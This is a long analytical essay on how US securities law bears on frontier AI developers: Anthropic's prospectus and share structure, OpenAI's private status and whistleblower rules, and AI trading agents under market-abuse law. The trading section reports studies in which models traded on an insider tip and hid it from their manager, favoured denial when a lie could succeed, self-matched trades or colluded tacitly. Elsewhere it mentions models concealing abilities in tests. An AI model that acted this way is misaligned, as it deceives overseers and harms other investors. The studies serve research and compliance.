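Item 303 requires management's discussion of the company's finances to describe known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on matters such as revenue, income or the cash it needs. That threshold is lower than "more likely than not" but higher than a remote possibility. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk could meet it. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all, according to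 Nolan.

An extinction risk of well under 1 percent would not be "reasonably likely" under Item 303, so it belongs among the risk factors, if it belongs in the filing at all. A safety problem falls under Item 303 when it starts to threaten the company's financial results. If Anthropic expected to delay its next flagship model because it could no longer trust its tests, and the delay would noticeably reduce revenue, management would have to discuss the delay under Item 303.

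### When a fact is material

Both rules depend on materiality. The Supreme Court defined it in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what two companies should have told shareholders voting on a merger. A fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", meaning that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information investors have. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered anything a shareholder *might* find important, because it feared that nervous managers would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

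The definition is much harder to apply to an event that may never happen than to a debt that a company already owes. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) addressed this problem. Basic, a manufacturing company, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the companies had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that test and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its expected magnitude for the company. A merger can decide whether a small company continues to exist, so talks may be material even when they will probably fail.

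### What a catastrophe is worth to a shareholder

Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe makes Anthropic's shares worthless. (This probability is purely illustrative.) At a value of $1.5 trillion, the expected loss to shareholders is:

0.005 × $1.5 trillion = $7.5 billion

That expected loss is about 42 cents on an $83 share. The price fell by more than $14 between the opening and the close on the first day of trading, so an investor might consider 42 cents unimportant. But *Basic* does not reduce the test to probability multiplied by magnitude, and the loss of the whole company is the largest a shareholder can face. A careful lawyer would disclose the risk. If the probability were 10 percent, the expected loss would be $150 billion, or $8.30 a share, and the case for disclosure would be overwhelming.

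If the same catastrophe cost everyone else $50 trillion, the expected loss to outsiders would be $250 billion, 33 times the expected loss to shareholders. Almost none of the outside loss affects the financial calculation, because shareholders are not personally liable for the company's debts and cannot lose more than the $1.5 trillion their shares are worth.

Smaller accidents show more clearly the gap between the damage an AI causes and the loss to its developer's investors. Suppose an AI agent running on Claude causes $40 billion of damage to thousands of businesses, and Anthropic eventually loses $10 billion through lawsuits, fines and cancelled contracts. For an investor, the loss is $10 billion, less than 1 percent of the company's value. The other $30 billion matters to the investor only if it later hurts Anthropic in another way, such as through a new law or a damaged reputation. If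 nobody could trace the damage to Claude, Anthropic might lose nothing.

Courts have generally asked whether a fact matters to an investment in the company making the disclosure, and have not required companies to report the damage they may do to the rest of an investor's portfolio. Large investors could reasonably object to counting the damage this way, because most of them own shares in hundreds of companies. A fund that holds Anthropic probably also holds some of the businesses its agent damaged, and would therefore care about the full $40 billion.

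Extinction is the extreme case because of its enormous magnitude, but an investor could do nothing about the risk except perhaps sell the shares and spend the money sooner, and no shareholder would survive to sue. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi remarks that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Paying for a false prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep other statements from misleading. They generally do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, or even that they read the document. The company has almost no defence once they prove the error. Directors, the officers who signed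 and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably.

Section 11 doesn't compensate buyers for anything they paid above the offering price. If someone bought an Anthropic share at the offering price of $83 and sold it for $50 before suing, the claim would be $33. Someone who paid $111.50, the first price on Nasdaq, and sold for $50 would also be limited to $33. If buyers of all 956 million shares had such a claim, the total would be about $31.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall, such as a drop in all AI stocks.

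A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders *could* misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it already knew that a firm had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. That case arose under a different securities law, but the same logic applies to a prospectus. Anthropic therefore had good reason to report its models' break-ins next to the general warning that models might exceed their authority.

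Section 11 therefore makes a company more candid and more long-winded, because leaving out a risk that later materialises could cost it billions, while adding a page costs almost nothing. Some of Anthropic's 93 pages are there to protect it in court, and they make the warnings investors most need harder to find.

### Reports after the listing

As a listed company, Anthropic must file an annual report with audited accounts and updated risk factors, and quarterly reports that include any material changes to those risks. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each report. The first annual report is due around the end of March 2027. Certain events, including some cyber incidents, also require a prompt report on Form 8-K.

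Investors have weaker rights over these reports. They usually have to rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, under which they must show that the company deceived them intentionally or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot use the rule to sue over an omission unless it made one of the company's statements misleading, even if Item 303 required the company to disclose the information. The SEC can still act against a company for an omission. The threat of private lawsuits is strongest for the prospectus, though Anthropic's models will be considerably more capable by the time most of its later reports appear.

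Executives' public statements can also lead to a claim under Rule 10b-5. According to WGCU, Amodei promised at the opening bell on November 19 that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. thezvi had understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If Anthropic later released a model that its own staff considered unsafe, shareholders might cite Amodei's promise, but they would probably struggle because courts often treat such broad promises as aspirations that no reasonable investor relies on.

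### Owning shares without control

Anthropic could tell investors that its tests had stopped working, release its next model the following day and still comply with the Securities Act. Disclosure is supposed to work because informed investors will sell their shares, demand changes or vote out directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can sell, but they cannot win a vote that the founders and the trust oppose.

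The company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote a share, together 49.9 percent of votes on general matters |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Google and Amazon, among others | A financial stake without votes |
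| E | Employees | Votes on special matters, with no financial stake |

The voting percentages come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the descriptions of classes N and E come from thezvi. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders decide by majority how to vote their single share, and their 50.1 percent of the vote also applies to elections for the remaining board seats and to shareholder proposals. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal for an independent safety audit even if every public investor voted for it.

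The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq governance rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL also reports that once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, which would slow a hostile takeover.

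Anthropic defends the arrangement as a protection for its mission. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public purpose. It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement could help safety if shareholders wanted a model released early and the founders wanted to wait, but it would equally let the founders release a model that shareholders wanted to delay.

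Investors still have some influence through the share price. Anthropic faces enormous computing bills and may need to sell more shares, so a low price would hurt it. But investors have most reason to push the price down over harms they expect to pay for, and the $40 billion accident above shows how much harm they may not have to pay for.

### The case for disclosure rules written for AI

Ilan Strauss, an economist who co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, and colleagues have proposed disclosure requirements specific to AI. The general rules let each developer decide which safety facts a shareholder would care about. As a result, Anthropic's filing contains vivid warnings but few measurements that an investor could compare from year to year or with SpaceX's.

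A specific rule might cover what the filing leaves out. It could require developers to report the share of their computing power that goes to safety work, calculated the same way every year. They could also report how often agents exceeded their authority, how much safety research the models themselves carry out, and which outside testers had access to a model before release. These disclosures would not stop a release, but they would make a falling safety share or a rising number of incidents hard to hide in 93 pages of text.

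Investors have a financial interest in these numbers because an incident can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and delayed products. The closer a measurement is to the company's finances, the easier it would be to legally defend mandatory disclosure as investor protection. The SEC's 2024 climate disclosure rule shows how such requirements can stall. Opponents sued at once, the SEC suspended the rule before it took effect, and in 2025 the agency's new leadership stopped defending it in court.

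Bad measurements could also do harm. A developer could raise its reported safety share by relabelling ordinary product testing, or lower its incident count by looking less carefully. Detailed descriptions of how an agent escaped its limits might help an attacker. Addressing these problems requires careful definitions and outside checks, but the SEC has little expertise in testing AI models.

### The SEC's case for less disclosure

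The SEC under its chairman, Paul Atkins, is moving to loosen the rules for public companies. Its agenda includes shorter risk-factor sections, a possible safe harbour from some lawsuits over those sections, less frequent reports and an end to the rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote.

The argument for shorter risk-factor sections is strong, and Anthropic's prospectus supports it. An investor reading 240 words a minute would need almost five hours to read its risk factors alone. A shorter section might lead with concealment by models, unauthorised access and the lack of insurance, and leave out risks that any large company faces.

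A safe harbour could help, because fear of lawsuits is one reason companies write so much. Anthropic's investors would lose very little if it protected companies for leaving out risks common to most businesses, such as recessions. But if it also covered risks specific to the company, a developer could stay silent about misbehaviour it already knew about. An existing safe harbour for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, when investors know least about the company, and a new one should probably do the same.

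Less frequent reporting would save companies money and might ease the pressure to produce good results every three months. It could also make it easier for a frontier developer to delay a release for safety reasons. Mills points out that pressure from public investors to beat competitors could increasingly clash with Anthropic's safety commitments, and a company that reports twice a year has more time to make up for a late release.

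The drawback of half-yearly reporting is that investors would learn of changes later. Suppose a developer found in early July that its safety tests had become unreliable. Under quarterly reporting, it would have to report a material change in its risks by about mid-November. Under half-yearly reporting, the news might not appear until the annual report the following year. The delay would matter more for a company whose main product changes every few months than for one that changes slowly, such as a railway.

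Shareholder proposals are the remaining target. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, can generally require the company to include a proposal in the material it sends out before its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, and Atkins has questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make advisory proposals. Critics also complain that activists with tiny holdings use proposals to make every shareholder pay for a debate about politics.

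Abolishing the shareholder-proposal rule would change little at Anthropic at first. An investor who bought at the listing could not qualify to submit a proposal until November 2027, and the founders could then vote down any proposal. Abolition would matter more at companies without a controlling shareholder, where a large minority vote can embarrass directors into acting.

Meta's experience shows that shareholder activists can identify a costly risk and still lack the power to make a company address it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. The activists' proposals could not force Meta to act because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes.

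## OpenAI before a listing

OpenAI is still a private company, so it reached a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 without publishing a prospectus or audited accounts. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

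A company normally has to register shares with the SEC before selling them, but sales to institutions and wealthy individuals are largely exempt. OpenAI can raise any amount this way and file only a short notice. The buyers negotiate for the information they want and usually promise to keep it confidential.

Everyone else relies on leaked figures, with no audited accounts to check them against. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by about half to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out, the loss was $13.5 billion. In October OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited by The Paypers (2026), but a $10 billion quarter implies $40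 billion a year. Both figures could be right if revenue was growing quickly and OpenAI multiplied its latest month's revenue by twelve.

### The 2,000-holder threshold

A company may have to file public reports even if it does not list its shares. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, it must register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million of assets and a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record. Five hundred holders are enough if they are not "accredited", a category that covers institutions and people above certain levels of income or wealth. Once registered, the company must file annual and quarterly reports, as Anthropic now must.

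Congress added section 12(g) in 1964, and for decades the limit was 500 holders of any kind. That limit helped push Google to list in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised it to 2,000 and stopped counting most people who received their shares as employee pay. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, describes the change as a bipartisan effort to let growing companies stay private longer, and accepts that it succeeded.

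A holder of record is, roughly, a name on the company's share register. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two holders, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, each owned about a quarter of the company. A mutual fund also counts as one holder, however many people have money in it.

OpenAI has been working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and retail investors, according to UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. If the banks found 10,000 such clients and each bought shares in their own name, OpenAI would immediately pass the section 12(g) threshold. If the banks instead put them into five funds, OpenAI would gain five holders. The SEC can count the people behind a fund if the company knows that the arrangement exists mainly to avoid section 12(g), but that would be hard to prove because banks have ordinary reasons to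 pool small investors.

### The case for a size test

Moini wants the reporting duty to depend on a company's characteristics, such as its valuation, revenue or number of employees. Moini starts from how much other businesses rely on AI developers. More than a million organisations use OpenAI's technology, and an outage of about 12 hours in June 2025 broke customer-service tools that companies had built on its models. Moini would use the existing annual and quarterly reports and thinks the change needs no new statute.

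That last claim looks wrong, because Congress wrote the holder numbers into section 12(g) and the SEC could not replace them with a valuation. But the SEC can define "held of record", and could change the definition to count the people behind funds. It had such a change on its agenda under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, but never proposed it, and the present leadership wants companies to disclose less.

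In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) urge Congress to reverse the 2012 changes instead. This would probably cover OpenAI, because employees who own shares would count again and OpenAI has thousands of them. It would not cover Moini's hypothetical company, which has 200 institutional holders and is valued at $500 billion.

Moini anticipates the objection that huge companies such as Cargill, Koch and Mars have stayed private without harm to the country, and replies that AI is becoming part of the economy's basic equipment. On that reasoning, disclosure is justified by the economy's dependence on a company, which a size test doesn't measure. A revenue threshold low enough to cover OpenAI would also cover Cargill. Congress could avoid this by limiting the test to frontier developers, as California and New York have done in their AI safety laws.

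Opponents can also argue that private investors can protect themselves, as SoftBank can by refusing to invest until it has seen the accounts. This argument is good for SoftBank but much weaker for an employee paid in shares or a retail client in a bank's fund. Reporting would also reveal a company's margins and contracts to competitors, although OpenAI can already read Anthropic's.

Valuation would be a poor trigger in any case. OpenAI sought $1.4 trillion in its autumn round and settled for $1.25 trillion as AI stocks fell. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the first part of the deal. A company close to a threshold could easily arrange such a deal at a lower price, whereas audited revenue is harder to adjust.

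Reports filed under a size test would reveal more about OpenAI's finances than about its models. Moini says securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety. The reports would carry less legal risk than Anthropic's prospectus, because a company that registers without selling shares does not face the near-automatic liability for errors under Section 11 of the Securities Act.

### Fraud in a private share sale

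The SEC's Rule 10b-5 applies to OpenAI even while the company is private. It bans material misstatements and misleading half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, registered or not, so it covers funding rounds and employees' sales of their shares. It protects sellers as well as buyers. In 2011, for example, the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, accusing it of buying back employees' shares at prices it knew were too low.

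The SEC has applied the ban to private companies' claims about AI. In October 2024 it settled a case against Rimar Capital USA, which had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors. Rimar and its owner, Itai Liptz, had told them that an affiliated firm traded shares and crypto assets automatically on an AI-driven platform. The SEC found the claims false. Liptz agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty, repay about $214,000 including interest, and be barred from the investment industry. A board member, Clifford Boro, agreed to pay $60,000. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

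Rimar was tiny, but the rule also applies to large companies. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million.

Silence alone is rarely fraud, which is an important limit for a frontier developer. If a developer told investors that its agents never exceeded their authority when its own tests had shown that they did, the investors and the SEC could sue. If it said nothing about agents, they would usually have no case. A private company, unlike a listed one, can largely choose which topics to discuss with investors.

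Only people who bought or sold the shares can bring a private claim. A business that lost money because it trusted a developer's safety promises would have to sue under another law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Regulators often learn of fraud from employees. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, therefore bans anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies and to agreements that no company ever enforced. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing workers give up any whistleblower award, which in large cases is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects.

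OpenAI's agreements became a public issue in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise it, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman about a complaint they had filed with the agency. They alleged that the company's agreements had:

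- barred staff from disparaging OpenAI, with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- made staff give up whistleblower awards.

They asked the SEC to inspect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell current and former staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

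There is no public record of an SEC charge against OpenAI over the complaint. In September 2024 the SEC fined seven other companies a total of more than $3 million for similar agreements, so it was willing to enforce the rule then. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, and the lack of a charge does not show that it found the agreements lawful.

Even if the whistleblowers had succeeded completely, they would have gotten only part of what they wanted. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not have freed Kokotajlo to warn the public about a dangerous model.

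### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI discovers that a new model can hide its abilities during tests. If executives have just assured investors that the tests are reliable, the engineer may have evidence of securities fraud and can report it to the SEC with federal protection against dismissal. If executives have told investors nothing, there may be no violation to report and therefore no such protection, even though the model is just as dangerous.

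Whistleblower protection also depends on whom an employee tells. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company fired him. He sued under Dodd-Frank but had never contacted the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected his claim because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission".

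An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect employees who report suspected fraud to a manager. But it generally applies only to companies that have registered shares or must file reports with the SEC. OpenAI's private status therefore reduces its workers' rights as well as its duties to investors:

| What the worker reports, and to whom | OpenAI while private | OpenAI once it registers its shares |
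|---|---|---|
| Suspected securities fraud, to the SEC | Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Suspected securities fraud, to a manager only | Neither Act | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| A danger that breaks no law | Neither Act | Neither Act |

Registration under section 12(g) would have the same effect here as a listing, a benefit of the size test that its supporters could emphasize more.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the problem in the last row in an open letter of June 2024. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California has since closed part of this gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if there has been no violation. It covers only those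 whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so a sales engineer who noticed the same problem might not qualify.

The U.S. Senate's pending *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further, covering any current or former employee or contractor who reports an "AI violation". The term includes a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so the worker would not need to identify a law that was broken. Reports to a manager, a regulator or Congress would all count. A worker who won a claim could get the job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

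The bill would also make retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from aviation whistleblower law, under which a worker need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the worker anyway.

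The bill would still not protect someone who went to a newspaper, because it covers only disclosures to officials, Congress and people inside the company. A researcher worried about superintelligence in general might also go unprotected, because that danger may be hard to describe as "specific".

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025. Twenty-two groups support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

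The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill could plausibly return because it has sponsors from both parties.

### When safety reports contradict the sales pitch

State AI laws have begun to require developers to keep a written record of their safety work, which securities law does not require of private developers. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements and adds confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that investors' lawyers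 will compare these records with what executives say elsewhere.

The lawyers have a precedent in a lawsuit against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. The whole story came out after California suspended Cruise's permit, and investors sued. In March 2025 a federal court let important parts of the case proceed, partly because the regulatory record contradicted Cruise's public statements. The judge decided only whether the investors had alleged enough to continue, so the ruling does not establish that anyone committed fraud.

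The court also found that calling the cars "fully driverless" was too loose to support a claim, since investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But the court could test the description "Level 4" against the facts, because an industry standard defines that level of autonomy.

Suppose a developer tells buyers in a private funding round that it has tested every model for dangerous capabilities "under our published framework". Its next summary to New York reveals that, before the sale, it had skipped the tests for one model. The framework gives the claim a definite meaning, and the summary helps show that the claim was false. Investors would still have to prove that executives knew it was false or were reckless, that the claim was material, that the investors relied on it, and that the truth coming out caused their loss. Connecticut's new law could help them prove what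 executives knew, because it requires quarterly reports to a large developer's officers and directors on the catastrophic risks that staff have raised internally.

Getting the documents may be the hardest part. In a private securities-fraud suit, plaintiffs usually cannot demand internal records until the case survives a motion to dismiss, and New York's summaries are confidential, so a published framework is more useful to investors at the start. The SEC can subpoena the internal records and the summaries, and an employee who has seen a contradiction can report it to the SEC with Dodd-Frank protection. Documents that state law requires can therefore be evidence of a securities violation, even when the danger they describe is lawful, provided that the developer told investors something different.

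The threat of lawsuits also encourages vagueness. Pao and colleagues advise companies to avoid words such as "all" and "every" in public, and to prefer plain language that nobody can check against a technical definition. A developer that follows this advice will be harder to sue, and its investors will learn less. State-required reports are less prone to vagueness because the laws specify what they must cover, and New York bans materially false or misleading submissions.

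Congress may weaken the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, circulated a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not yet published the text.

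## AI trading agents and the rules against market abuse

Since May 2026, customers of the American broker Robinhood have been able to connect an AI agent to a dedicated account and let it trade for them. Robinhood (2026) promised spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly. Customers can let the agent trade without approving each order, and the company's terms make them responsible for whatever it does, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026).

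An AI trading agent could break a market rule without anyone telling it to. US regulators might then struggle to prove fraud or manipulation, because most of the rules against them require showing that a person acted intentionally or recklessly. EU and UK authorities can often act on the effect of the trades instead. Regulators in all three jurisdictions can also punish a firm for weak controls without proving intent.

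### A tip, a trade and a misleading report

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm that was pressing it for better results. The model received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It traded on the tip and then left it out of its report to its manager, although no instruction told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, some of which encouraged profit while others strongly discouraged insider trading.

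GPT-4 is now several generations old. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured denying that it had received inside information. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models' answers therefore depended partly on whether a lie could work. The size of the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 points with negative phrasing.

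Shkolnikov doubts that the original experiment showed GPT-4 forming its own plan to deceive. Scheurer and colleagues had supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, and they sampled the model's answers with some randomness, so it could sometimes give an answer it ranked lower. In the new tests, Gemma's preference for concealment was about 48 points higher when it was told to hide its source than when it was given only a motive to do so. For Qwen the difference was 24 points. This is a good reason not to attribute criminal intent to the model, but it helps a compliance officer less, because the report is false either way.

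### Fraud and the missing state of mind

Insider trading in the US usually falls under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's fraud rule. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a small Chicago brokerage sued its auditors for failing to notice that its president had taken their money for escrow accounts that did not exist. The Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough and that the rule requires "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It left open whether recklessness would be enough. Appeals courts have since accepted that it is, and they generally define it as ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have known about it.

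American law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, so in a case like WhiteStone's the SEC would have to prove that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the tip breached a duty. If no employee knew of the tip, the firm would have a strong defence, and a stronger one if the agent hid its source. The firm would be in a much worse position if it had ignored an earlier test in which the same agent traded on a tip.

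The SEC has an easier route under section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, which requires a registered adviser to keep and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. If WhiteStone let its trading agent read messages from staff who work on mergers, with no filter or review, the SEC could bring a case over the firm's policies without proving that anyone meant to trade on a tip.

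In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 bars people and companies from using inside information to trade. The UK kept the regulation, with amendments, after leaving the EU. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), decided under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can presume that someone who trades while holding inside information has used it, though the trader can rebut the presumption. WhiteStone could argue that only its software received the tip. A regulator could reply that a firm ought to know what is in the messages it has its agent read, and this seems the better argument.

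### Orders placed to be withdrawn

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them, usually to make supply or demand look larger than it is. Congress explicitly banned it in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under the ban, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

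Coscia's programs placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. Large sell orders pushed the price down, the small buy order went through at the lower price, and the programs withdrew the large orders within a fraction of a second. They then did the same in reverse. Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months in 2011 and received a three-year prison sentence. Software did the trading, but important evidence of intent came from the programmer, who testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work like a decoy.

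Suppose instead that a customer tells an agent only to earn as much as it can from wheat futures, and the agent discovers the same pattern by trial and error. The agent's log might record a plan to cancel the large orders, but that is evidence of the customer's intent only if the customer read it and let the agent continue. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, has said that recklessness is not enough for spoofing. Recklessness is enough under a broader CFTC rule against manipulative schemes, so a customer who ignored obvious warnings would still risk liability. LexBlog concludes that the extent of liability for an autonomous agent's trades will stay unclear until the CFTC issues guidance or brings cases.

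Under Article 12 of the EU regulation, orders can be manipulative if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article expressly covers cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. A European regulator would therefore not need to prove that anyone had planned the pattern before fining a firm that ran the wheat agent. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15 percent of its annual turnover. Intent still affects the size of the fine, and criminal charges generally require it. The regulator would also have to explain why these particular cancellations were misleading, since honest traders routinely cancel orders.

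*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models trade when they have a legitimate task. In 1,680 simulated sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought a fixed quantity or acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. The model made a new decision every minute for 12 minutes. The only alerts were for self-matching, in which a trader's buy order meets its own sell order, and none were for spoofing-like patterns. Without controls, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240.

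Self-matching can make a market look busier than it is. US securities law bans it when the purpose is to create that false appearance, and nothing suggests that this was Sonnet's purpose. But under Rule 5210 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, brokers must have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades by a single algorithm, even if the trades are accidental. In the experiment, automatic checks that rejected self-matching orders stopped all self-trades. The full set of checks also cut Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent, mostly through a limit on how many prices it could quote at once.

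Sonnet did not learn to trade more carefully from the checks, so an agent that has a clean record with such a filter might still self-match without it. The lack of spoofing alerts is also only modestly reassuring, because automated searches in the same study found order patterns that the surveillance rules missed.

### Collusion without an agreement

Agents could also harm other investors by learning not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which two traders knew an asset's true value. If they buy or sell heavily, the price moves towards the true value and their advantage shrinks. They earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to trade more while the other holds back.

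Each trader was a simple learning program that kept a running estimate of the profit from each order size. It usually chose the size with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. The two programs could not communicate, but both could see the previous period's price. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market, continuing each one until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

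When other investors did little random trading, the programs earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would have, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could make. Both programs restrained their trading, but if the price moved far from its usual level, both traded aggressively for a period or two. This cut both programs' profits, which gave each a reason to keep restraining its trading. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

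In noisier markets, the programs reached a similar result through flawed learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". After an unlucky loss on a large order, a program tended to avoid large orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average.

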